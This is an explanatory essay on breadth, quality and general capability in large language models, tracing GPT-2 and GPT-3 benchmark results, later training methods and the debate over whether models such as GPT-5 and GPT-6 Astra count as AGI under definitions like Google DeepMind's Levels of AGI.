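# Breadth, quality and general capability in large language models

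## How one text predictor came to do many tasks

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People use them to translate news articles, write and fix computer programs, draft essays, summarise reports and answer questions on almost any subject. The quality of the results ranges from bad to good enough to pass for an expert's work, and is often hard to predict.

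Researchers disagree about whether this range amounts to general capability, partly because they disagree about what the phrase means. It can mean that a system does many tasks, that it does them all to a decent standard, that it can pick up unfamiliar tasks, or that one common ability underlies its separate successes. A model could have some of these properties and lack the rest. The early history helps here, because the first such models gained their range from training on a single task, predicting text. Their developers did not build them as translators or programmers.

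### Predicting the next word

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the true token would have scored a little higher. This happens billions of times over. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole text made of tokens s₁ to sₙ (the bar means "given"):

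p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

Learning to predict text can teach a network to translate because ordinary text is full of tasks that somebody has already done. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found English web pages in which a writer quotes a French sentence and then gives the English for it. To predict the English well, a network has to do something close to translating the French. The same holds for questions followed by their answers, articles that end with a summary, and comments in a program followed by the code they describe.

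More formally, suppose a training passage consists of an instruction to translate, an English text and its French version. A system built only for translation is scored on the French tokens, while a text predictor is scored on every token, including the French ones, so a perfect predictor of such passages would also be a perfect translator of them. But real networks are not perfect predictors, because they have limited capacity to spread over all the text there is. Radford and colleagues reported that in preliminary experiments, networks learned tasks much more slowly this way than by training on them directly. A perfect predictor would also match the text as people wrote it, including their mistakes. The argument gives no reason to expect equal quality across tasks.

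Getting a particular task out of a trained predictor takes a suitable opening. Take these three lines:

```
the bread = le pain
the sea = la mer
the moon =
```

The three lines contain no instruction. But a list that starts this way very probably continues with the French for the third phrase, so a well-trained network assigns a high probability to "la", and then to "lune" after "la". Without the first two lines, "the moon =" could just as well continue with a definition or a line of code. The two examples turn a general predictor into a translator for one request without changing any of its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the term "prompting" for wording the input to induce a task. Prompts with no worked example are zero-shot, those with one are one-shot, and those with several are few-shot.

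### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The 2019 paper introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Its training text came from about eight million web pages, which the team collected by following links that users of the forum Reddit had rated well. GPT-2 beat the best published results for text prediction on seven of eight standard datasets. The team then tested it on tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do.

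Most of those results were poor. In translation from English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. Swapping the words one by one with an automatically built dictionary does slightly better. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. It is a little surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, since the team had filtered out non-English pages and only about ten megabytes of French had slipped through. To get summaries, the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after news articles. The summaries barely outscored three sentences picked from the article at random, though they were clearly worse without the cue. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Its best result was in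 reading comprehension, where it scored 55 and people score 89, but it often seemed to rely on shortcuts such as answering a "who" question with some name from the document. Radford and colleagues called its performance on such tasks "far from use-able" in practice.

A year later OpenAI scaled the same basic design up more than a hundredfold to make GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on dozens of tasks, usually with between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt. The paper clearly shows that GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks, with very uneven results. Some observers saw GPT-2 and GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence, an argument discussed in its own section below.

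Translation is the clearest example. BLEU scores are not really comparable across target languages, so the useful comparison is with earlier systems that also learned without large sets of paired translations.

| Direction | GPT-3, few-shot (BLEU) | Best earlier system of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| English to French | 32.6 | 37.5 |
| German to English | 40.6 | 35.2 |
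| English to German | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 33.1 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 35.2 |

GPT-3 outperformed the systems it was compared with in every translation into English but in none from English. The comparison slightly favors GPT-3, because its prompts held up to 64 translated pairs. The most likely cause of the difference between directions is that 93% of its training text, by word count, was English. Brown and colleagues also suspected the method of splitting text into tokens, which they had reused from GPT-2 and which suited English.

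GPT-3's arithmetic results were stranger. On 2,000 random problems of each kind, it got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. A constant error rate per digit would not explain this drop, because a rate low enough for a perfect score at two digits would leave nearly all the five-digit sums correct. GPT-3 was also better at three-digit subtraction (94.2%) than at three-digit addition. Memorised answers don't explain much either, since a search of the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17 of them.

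In another test, about 80 people in the United States read short news articles, some written by journalists and some by GPT-3 from a real headline and subtitle. They correctly identified the source 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When a deliberately bad model wrote the articles, readers were right 86% of the time. A second test of GPT-3, with articles of about 500 words, also gave 52%. GPT-3's results are impressive, but the tests measured whether its prose passed for human, not whether it was accurate. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, and an editor checking for accuracy would have had to cut much of what it wrote.

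In the same paper, GPT-3's results were uneven in a way one would not expect from a student. It beat the average college applicant on word analogies, 65.2% to 57%, but did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Brown and colleagues were also unsure whether examples in a prompt teach a task or only point to one that the network picked up in training. Translation must have come from training, but GPT-3 seemed to learn some artificial puzzles from the prompt. Its success rate at removing stray characters from between the letters of a word rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with many, although the team could not rule out that similar puzzles had been in the training text.

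### Breadth, quality and the floor between them

A few defined terms make results like these easier to discuss, and a handyman who advertises tiling, plumbing, wiring, plastering and carpentry can illustrate them. Quality is how good his work is on one of those jobs, as judged by someone competent to assess it. Breadth is the number of jobs he can do at or above a stated standard, called the quality floor. Reliability is whether the tenth tap he fits holds as well as the first. A benchmark would be a fixed set of trial jobs with a marking sheet, which a landlord could give to every handyman to compare them.

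How many tasks a model can do depends, more than it may seem, on the floor, meaning the minimum score that counts as being able to do a task. Anyone who claims that a model "can do" a great many things has chosen a floor, even if they don't mention it. Someone who gets the water running is a plumber if that is the only test, but perhaps not if the pipes have to pass an inspection. Researchers tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. With a floor of 90% correct, it can do three of them. At 80% it can do four, at 20% eight, and at 5% all ten.

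The same figures barely measure reliability. They come from 2,000 different problems of each kind, so they don't show whether GPT-3 would get a particular sum right again after a trivial change of wording.

### Training after prediction

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, did not expect prediction alone to keep bringing improvements forever. They pointed out that the training objective gives every token equal weight, however little it matters, and that a useful assistant should perhaps pursue goals. A more immediate problem was that a plausible continuation of a web page containing a question is more questions, which don't help a user who wants an answer.

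OpenAI's remedy was to train on human feedback, in three steps described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to push the first network towards outputs that the second scored highly. Judges preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The original seems to have had much of this ability already, since Ouyang and colleagues noted that it could often do the same tasks with more careful prompting. However, scores fell on several benchmarks,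 including French-to-English translation, until the team mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training.

A later method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, does without the human judges. It trains a model on problems whose outcomes a program can check, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning ability to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. The checks were simple and included matching the final answer against a key and running the code, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and safety, across all kinds of request, only in a later round.

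A proposed solution to an equation is right or wrong, and a program passes or fails its tests, but there is no such check for a short story or a piece of philosophy. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports that reinforcement learning works less well for tasks without such a check. The Decoder likewise separates code and mathematics from writing and consulting. So the newer training may well have widened some gaps in quality between tasks while raising the general level.

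At its release, R1 could not use a search engine or even a calculator. Developers now routinely connect models to both, and to programs that run code, through a harness. This is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. GPT-3 had trouble with five-digit sums, but a model can now avoid that trouble by passing them to a calculator. Today's systems still produce text one token at a time, but years of further training have shaped which tokens they produce, and the harness turns some of those tokens into actions. "Mere text predictors" is accurate about how these systems started but a poor description of what people now test, which is usually a model and a harness together.

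### "Jagged intelligence"

The usual term for this uneven pattern, "jagged intelligence", comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a social-media post of 25 July 2024. Karpathy was describing how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but still fail at very silly ones, such as telling whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Within minutes Ethan Mollick, a co-author of a 2023 trial with consultants, replied that his team had already written of a "jagged technological frontier", and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

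Karpathy was mainly contrasting models with people. Human knowledge and problem-solving, he wrote in a passage that Metz quotes, are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* similarly observes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this is not true of current AI. This correlation in people is why we infer so much about a stranger from a single good performance. If the observation about AI is right, the same inference about a model is unsafe. But a social-media post is not a measurement, and people have uneven talents too. Test scores are better than anecdotes for settling whether models' abilities rise together.

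Anecdotes also go out of date. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others listed in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared. New ones keep turning up. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, when a software engineer in Sri Lanka asked several leading chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away, they advised him to walk, even though he had told them he had to take his car there.

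## The argument that doing many tasks shows general capability

People who credit language models with general intelligence know about mistakes like the repair-shop one, but they think the range of successes counts for more. Their usual term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has many definitions. Most of them ask for roughly human performance across most mental tasks. The argument goes like this:

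1. A language model does a wide range of tasks competently.
2. Its developers did not train it separately for most of them.
3. When a person does a wide range of tasks, we put it down to general intelligence, and no other explanation fits the model better.
4. So the model has general intelligence too.

Some proponents use "general" to mean only that a system does many tasks nobody built it for. Their conclusion nearly restates the evidence, so they hardly need the third step. The remaining dispute is over how well a system must do a task to count as doing it "competently". Other proponents use "general" to mean that some general ability inside the model produces its successes. They need the third step, and most of the objections are to that step.

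### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made an early version of the case in February 2019. A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied, in a post carried by the SSC Podcast (2019), that people do the same. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and the best one keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which we no longer call plagiarism. In his view, GPT-2 and a human writer differ in how finely they blend. He had described prediction as much of what the brain does, and as "a pretty general algorithm", in his preceding post on the blog, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*

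If people are also blenders, then blending doesn't rule out intelligence, but that gives little reason to think GPT-2 was intelligent. It might still have blended far too coarsely, and its English-to-French translations suggest that it did. Alexander seems to have made only a modest claim. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* gives the title of the podcast episode as "GPT-2 as a step towards General Intelligence".

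The philosopher David Chalmers went a bit further a year later, in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), a collection of short essays. GPT-3 contained no major new technology, he wrote, yet it showed "hints of general intelligence". One of his examples was a letter puzzle that asks what iijjkk goes to if abc goes to abd. Melanie Mitchell, a fellow student of his, had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve these puzzles. GPT-3 did a reasonable job on them, giving answers such as iijjll. Copycat was still better, but Chalmers was impressed because nobody had built or specially prepared GPT-3 for the puzzles.

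He concluded that there might be a mindless path to AGI, since training on the statistics of text is mindless but doing it really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence. To him, GPT-3's abilities suggested at least a weak form of intelligence, if we measure intelligence by behaviour. He thought human-level AGI was probably still decades away.

Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti dismissed the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI as "uninformed science fiction", in a passage Blunt quotes in *Imitating Imitation*. They relied on three tests, of mathematics, semantics and ethics, which Blunt thinks had significant flaws. Even sound tests like these would mostly have shown that GPT-3 did some tasks badly, which Chalmers had already granted.

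GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues called their report on early experiments with it *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) cites the "sparks" claim alongside a bolder one, that existing models were already AGI. The next section discusses the grading scheme that paper proposes.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the bolder claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They found that the leading models were general in five ways: in topics, tasks, types of input and output, languages, and what they called instructability. Their argument depends mostly on instructability. A narrow system, even one trained on a hundred tasks, does the tasks its engineers chose, whereas a language model can take its task from the prompt. Their example is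 a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, a category that hardly anyone has had reason to write about.

They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable but which people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison separates breadth from quality well, but it is weaker as evidence of general capability, because ENIAC's range followed from its design. Its engineers knew which kinds of instruction it could carry out and how these combined. Nobody can work out from a language model's design which tasks it will do well, so people have to find its range by testing.

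Although Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think AGI has arrived, they conceded that a model that passes an exam may lack the abilities we would assume in a person who passed it. When a person passes a law exam, they noted, we assume a range of related competence, but developers often tune a model narrowly to the type of question on the exam. The model can then pass without being anything like a qualified lawyer.

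### The case in 2026

The fullest recent version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, as a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth, meaning abilities across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability, because no individual person would meet all four requirements.

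Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers and reject the idea that any single test is decisive. The first tier is roughly the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They think that the leading models meet the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

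The argument is an inference to the best explanation. A passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* says that we don't look inside other people's heads for intelligence; "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". It argues that we should judge machines the same way.

The first tier doesn't add much. In March 2025 other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. But fluent writing easily sways people, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warned, and in 2020 readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from journalists' work. The second tier is much more serious evidence, but it counts successes and has no obvious rule for subtracting failures. When critics point to "hallucination", the confident invention of facts, Chen and his co-authors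 reply that people have false memories and biases too. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that models make very different mistakes from people. That matters if we are arguing by analogy with people, because a person who could win an olympiad medal would almost certainly remember to take the car to the repair shop.

In September 2026, company executives made the claim. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, named a test in his response to Huang, a set of ten varied tasks that he had drawn up with Miles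 Brundage. The next section covers these tasks.

Astra's results are extremely strong on some tests but much weaker on others. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automation. The AGI Society also points out that it is easy to credit Astra with another model's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A different internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Adding the two models' successes together gives OpenAI a broad record, but the first premise is about the breadth of a single system.

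### Breadth in the training text

A simpler explanation of this range is that the training text covers nearly everything people write about. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They complained that outsiders didn't know how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on. Without that number, it was hard to say what its exam results meant.

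Marcus and Davis also listed tasks that models of the time got wrong even though the training text presumably explains them explicitly, such as five-digit multiplication and following the rules of chess. These failures are compatible with the idea that models mirror their training text, though they seem at first to count against it. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and the web can't contain worked answers to more than a small fraction of them. A system that had learned answers without learning the method would fail in this way.

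Finally, they argued that usefulness for many purposes isn't intelligence. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and others later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency, yet nobody thinks the chips are AGI. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to write a new program for each use of a graphics chip, while people can often give a language model a new task in one sentence.

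One can answer the main objection by accepting part of it. Radford and colleagues wanted to replace "narrow experts" with "competent generalists", and they expected the training text to contain demonstrations of the tasks. A model that learned to translate from translations on the web can still translate, just as a person who learned from a phrasebook can. The demonstrations cast doubt only on the inference that the model can also do tasks the training text doesn't cover.

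Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, tried a task of the second kind for the 2020 collection. She invented a language called Roish, which was almost certainly not in GPT-3's training data, and GPT-3 identified the rule. She was unsure whether it had generalised to a new task or combined patterns it had already seen, and she had begun to doubt that anyone could easily distinguish the two. Her doubt seems right for a single example. Every new task resembles some old ones, so it is more useful to measure how quickly performance falls as the resemblance weakens.

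The examples from 2023 are out of date, and Astra's mathematics results make the complaint about five-digit multiplication seem especially so. The complaint about undisclosed training data still applies to any model whose developer keeps the data private, however good the scores are.

### The same output from different causes

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected on Daily Nous to the way Chen and his co-authors treat people and machines alike. He argued that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible input would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in behaviour.

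The usual answer is that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs of 100 tokens, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin knows this but thinks it is irrelevant, since he is only showing that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. He is right as a matter of logic. But Chen and his co-authors are looking for the best explanation of what a real system does, and a table that could not exist cannot provide one. A network that fits in a data centre has to exploit regularities in language and in the subjects people write about. The arithmetic does not show whether it does so with one general ability or with thousands of separate tricks.

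Maudlin's second argument is better. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell you that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If you learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a quick look would no longer be enough. The fruit would look the same, but you'd know of another way it could have got there. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models to produce text like ours. Anyone inferring a cause from its effects should take such knowledge into account, so doing so here is not prejudice against machines.

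Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, that we have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, but we have one for language models because we know that they predict tokens statistically. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

No machine could meet this demand, because every machine's behaviour has a complete mechanistic explanation, and presumably every brain's does too. The phrase "it predicts the next token" also doesn't explain much. It describes what the developers trained the network to do, but not what the network computes to do it, which might be a shallow association in one case and a step-by-step method in another. According to Johnson, Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* Comment with three others, admits that the field lacks a detailed explanation of how these abilities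 emerged.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would also reject Maudlin's objection. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it requires a system both to pass a test and to be built in a particular way. They think passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should write a better test. That is a fair rule for scoring tests, but it doesn't answer Maudlin, who asks what a pass is evidence of. If a student and a model that has already seen the exam questions both pass, they get the same mark, but we shouldn't expect them to perform equally well afterwards.

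### General over which tasks?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, objects to the word "general", arguing that no system is general over all possible problems. A simple count supports him. At eight bits per character, there are 2⁴⁸ strings of six characters, or about 281 trillion. Each way of sorting them into two groups is a different rule, so there are about 2 to the power of 281 trillion rules. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 2.8 trillion bits, so they have at most 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion different settings. GPT-3 could therefore implement only a tiny fraction of the rules. A similar limit applies to any brain with a finite capacity.

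Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that general does not mean universal. Chen and his co-authors agree, and mention that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no person can do. This seems to settle the matter, since nearly all of the rules in the count are random lists that nobody would want to learn. But if "general" doesn't cover all possible tasks, anyone who uses the word should say which tasks it does cover.

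The *Nature* Comment is inconsistent about which tasks count, as Daniel Story noticed on Daily Nous. It starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and some of those tasks involve moving about and handling objects. When critics raise these tasks, Chen and his co-authors reply that requiring a body shows a bias towards humans, and they cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. But they had already used human abilities to define the range of tasks. The Comment can reasonably leave out bodily tasks, but it should then state that its claim covers a smaller set.

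Agüera y Arcas now emphasizes language. He told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that predicting text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering language leads to a broader capacity. He also regards how well a system performs as separate from how general it is, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Two researchers who helped to establish AGI as a field are unconvinced. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself. A model could do a great many tasks without meeting Bach's standard for learning or Goertzel's for originality.

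### Whether the label matters

Some critics accept that a model may meet some definition of AGI but deny that much follows from this. They don't see AGI as a milestone, because a company's announcement doesn't change what its model can do, and the economic effects depend on how quickly other firms find uses for the model, a process that took decades with electricity. Steven Pinker doubts the goal itself, and asks why anyone should care whether the best autonomous driver would also make a good babysitter.

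Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that the word "general" hides disagreements. They find at least eight notions of generality in machine learning, including doing a variety of tasks, succeeding on unseen data, accepting many types of input, surprising people, and having a general internal representation. Instructability is close to another notion on their list, the ability to take problems in a general language, which they trace to a 1965 paper. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

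They have a good case against the label "AGI". But even if everyone stopped using it, a user would still need to know whether success on tested tasks predicts success on untested ones. Pinker's question has a similar answer, since anyone who wants a single assistant for a whole office cares a lot about whether skill at one job carries over to the next.

### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish three assumptions that are usually made together. *Generality* is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, *stability* that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and *realism* that success comes from a real inner property called intelligence. They suggest keeping generality as something to measure and dropping intelligence as its explanation, and they think evaluation can do without both stability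 and realism.

Their definition of generality is an average. Let f(t) be a model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q(t) be the share of the work that task t makes up. For a finite list of tasks,

generality = sum over all tasks of Q(t) × f(t)

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on programming and 0.3 on short stories. Its generality is 0.78 if programming makes up 80% of the work and stories 20%, but 0.42 if those shares are reversed. The model is the same in both cases, so a generality score means little without a justification for the task weights Q.

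An average can also hide which tasks a model fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails the trivial tasks and the other fails the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty, measure how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale, and use one divided by that spread as a second measure of generality. But this measure doesn't distinguish their own two cases. Suppose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10, and one model solves only the tasks below 9, while the other solves only those above 1. Both models' successes cover an unbroken range of nine units, so the formula gives them the same spread and the same generality. The plot of success against difficulty does show the difference, so it would be better to report that.

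Their empirical argument against intelligence is that models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence, since voters may also be responding to style. Their theoretical argument is more persuasive. Scores on different tasks can rise and fall together because the tasks require some of the same skills. Summarising a contract and answering questions about it both require reading the contract, so a model that improves at reading improves at both. By Occam's razor, we don't need to suppose that intelligence is also behind the scores.

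How much this helps depends on how far the skills needed for different tasks overlap. If a few shared skills mattered for nearly every task, they would be hard to distinguish from a common ability. Doing without explanations also limits what can be predicted. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over n independently drawn tasks makes the estimate about √n times more precise, so a hundred tasks give roughly ten times the precision of one. But this holds for further tasks drawn from the same mix. The average doesn't help predict performance on a task outside the mix, because that requires some view of why the model succeeded on the others.

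### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A model may do well on many tasks because it has seen similar ones, because it has many partly overlapping skills, or because a common ability underlies its successes. We would expect a high score on a long list of familiar tasks under all three explanations, so adding more of these tasks has done little to settle the argument.

To test the first explanation, an experimenter would vary familiarity and difficulty separately. Building on Askell's invented language, they could write puzzles in a well-known language and in several invented ones, with equally complex rules, and give the same puzzles to a group of people to check that the difficulty matches. If the model's score drops sharply as the languages get less like its training text, while the people's scores hold steady, its breadth depends heavily on what it has seen. If its score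 depends on the complexity of the rules and hardly changes with the language, it has learned something that carries over to unfamiliar languages.

That result would still leave open whether one ability or many were responsible. To find out, an experimenter could train the model further on one new kind of task and then retest it on others, including some that share no obvious parts with the first. If the model relies on overlapping skills, it should improve only on tasks that share parts with the new one, whereas a common ability, if the training improved it, should produce gains on nearly all tasks. Musser notes that people with brain injuries can lose language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, and that Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in language models. Researchers could check this by disabling parts of a network one at a time. If disabling each part worsened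 performance on almost every task, that would be much stronger evidence for a common ability than any list of accomplishments has been.

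## Definitions that require a level of quality as well as breadth

Most published definitions of AGI set a standard for how well a system performs, regardless of what causes its successes. Writing such a definition requires deciding which tasks count, how well a system must do them, and whose work to compare it with. Researchers and lawmakers have made these choices so differently that the same model can meet one definition and fail another. This section uses GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as an example because it is one of only two models with published scores under the most detailed definition.

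### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI before proposing their own in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. One of the nine was Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the leading models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and her colleagues agreed that breadth is crucial but objected that it isn't enough to make a model AGI if the model's code or mathematics isn't reliably correct.

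"Levels of AGI" grades a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a model's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

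| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People doing small jobs through a website, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
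| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

A later version of *Levels of AGI* renames Level 4 "Exceptional". Level 0 includes calculators, which are better at arithmetic than any person, so it is not really the bottom of the performance scale.

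Morris and colleagues put the leading language models of September 2023 at Level 1 in the general column, "Emerging AGI". They judged these models Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. The grid therefore also lists the models as Competent narrow AI for those few tasks. Later accounts disagree about where this placed the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only the narrow entry and contrasts it with "any level of genuine AGI", which is a mistake, because Emerging AGI is a level of AGI, although the lowest one.

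Level 1 has a very low threshold. In French translation, an unskilled person is someone who knows no French, and even GPT-2 could do a little better than that. The level extends to work just below that of the median person who can translate French, so models at opposite ends of it would differ greatly in usefulness.

The comparison group matters at least as much as the percentile. Suppose that one adult in a thousand can translate from Czech to German, and that a model does it better than 20% of those who can. The model is well short of Competent at this task, but it is above the 99.9th percentile of all adults, because nearly all of them can't do it. A developer could truthfully report either figure. Morris and colleagues seem to use the wrong group when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Their own rule calls for comparing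 it with people who can draw.

They do not settle which tasks count or how many a system has to pass. They want a broad set of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and they suggest a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding. Their grades require the minimum performance on "most" tasks, which could mean 51%, but they expect the right share to be very high, though probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken strictly, this would disqualify a model that failed a handful of questions like the one about the repair shop, even if it did everything else superbly.

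*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a dispute. It gives the grid high marks for making generality explicit, but only partial marks for its percentiles, which need more specification, and for revision, because nobody has fixed a procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks. I think the lack of a task list is a more serious problem, because without one, two people who agree on the whole grid can still place GPT-5 at different levels, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

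### Degrees of breadth

The grid has just two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. They propose five steps above a null value:

| Step | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
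| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different mental abilities, such as language, logic and creative work | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None given |

They are right that the grid's columns don't show degrees of generality, but Morris and colleagues defined generality as a range of tasks, which already allows for degrees.

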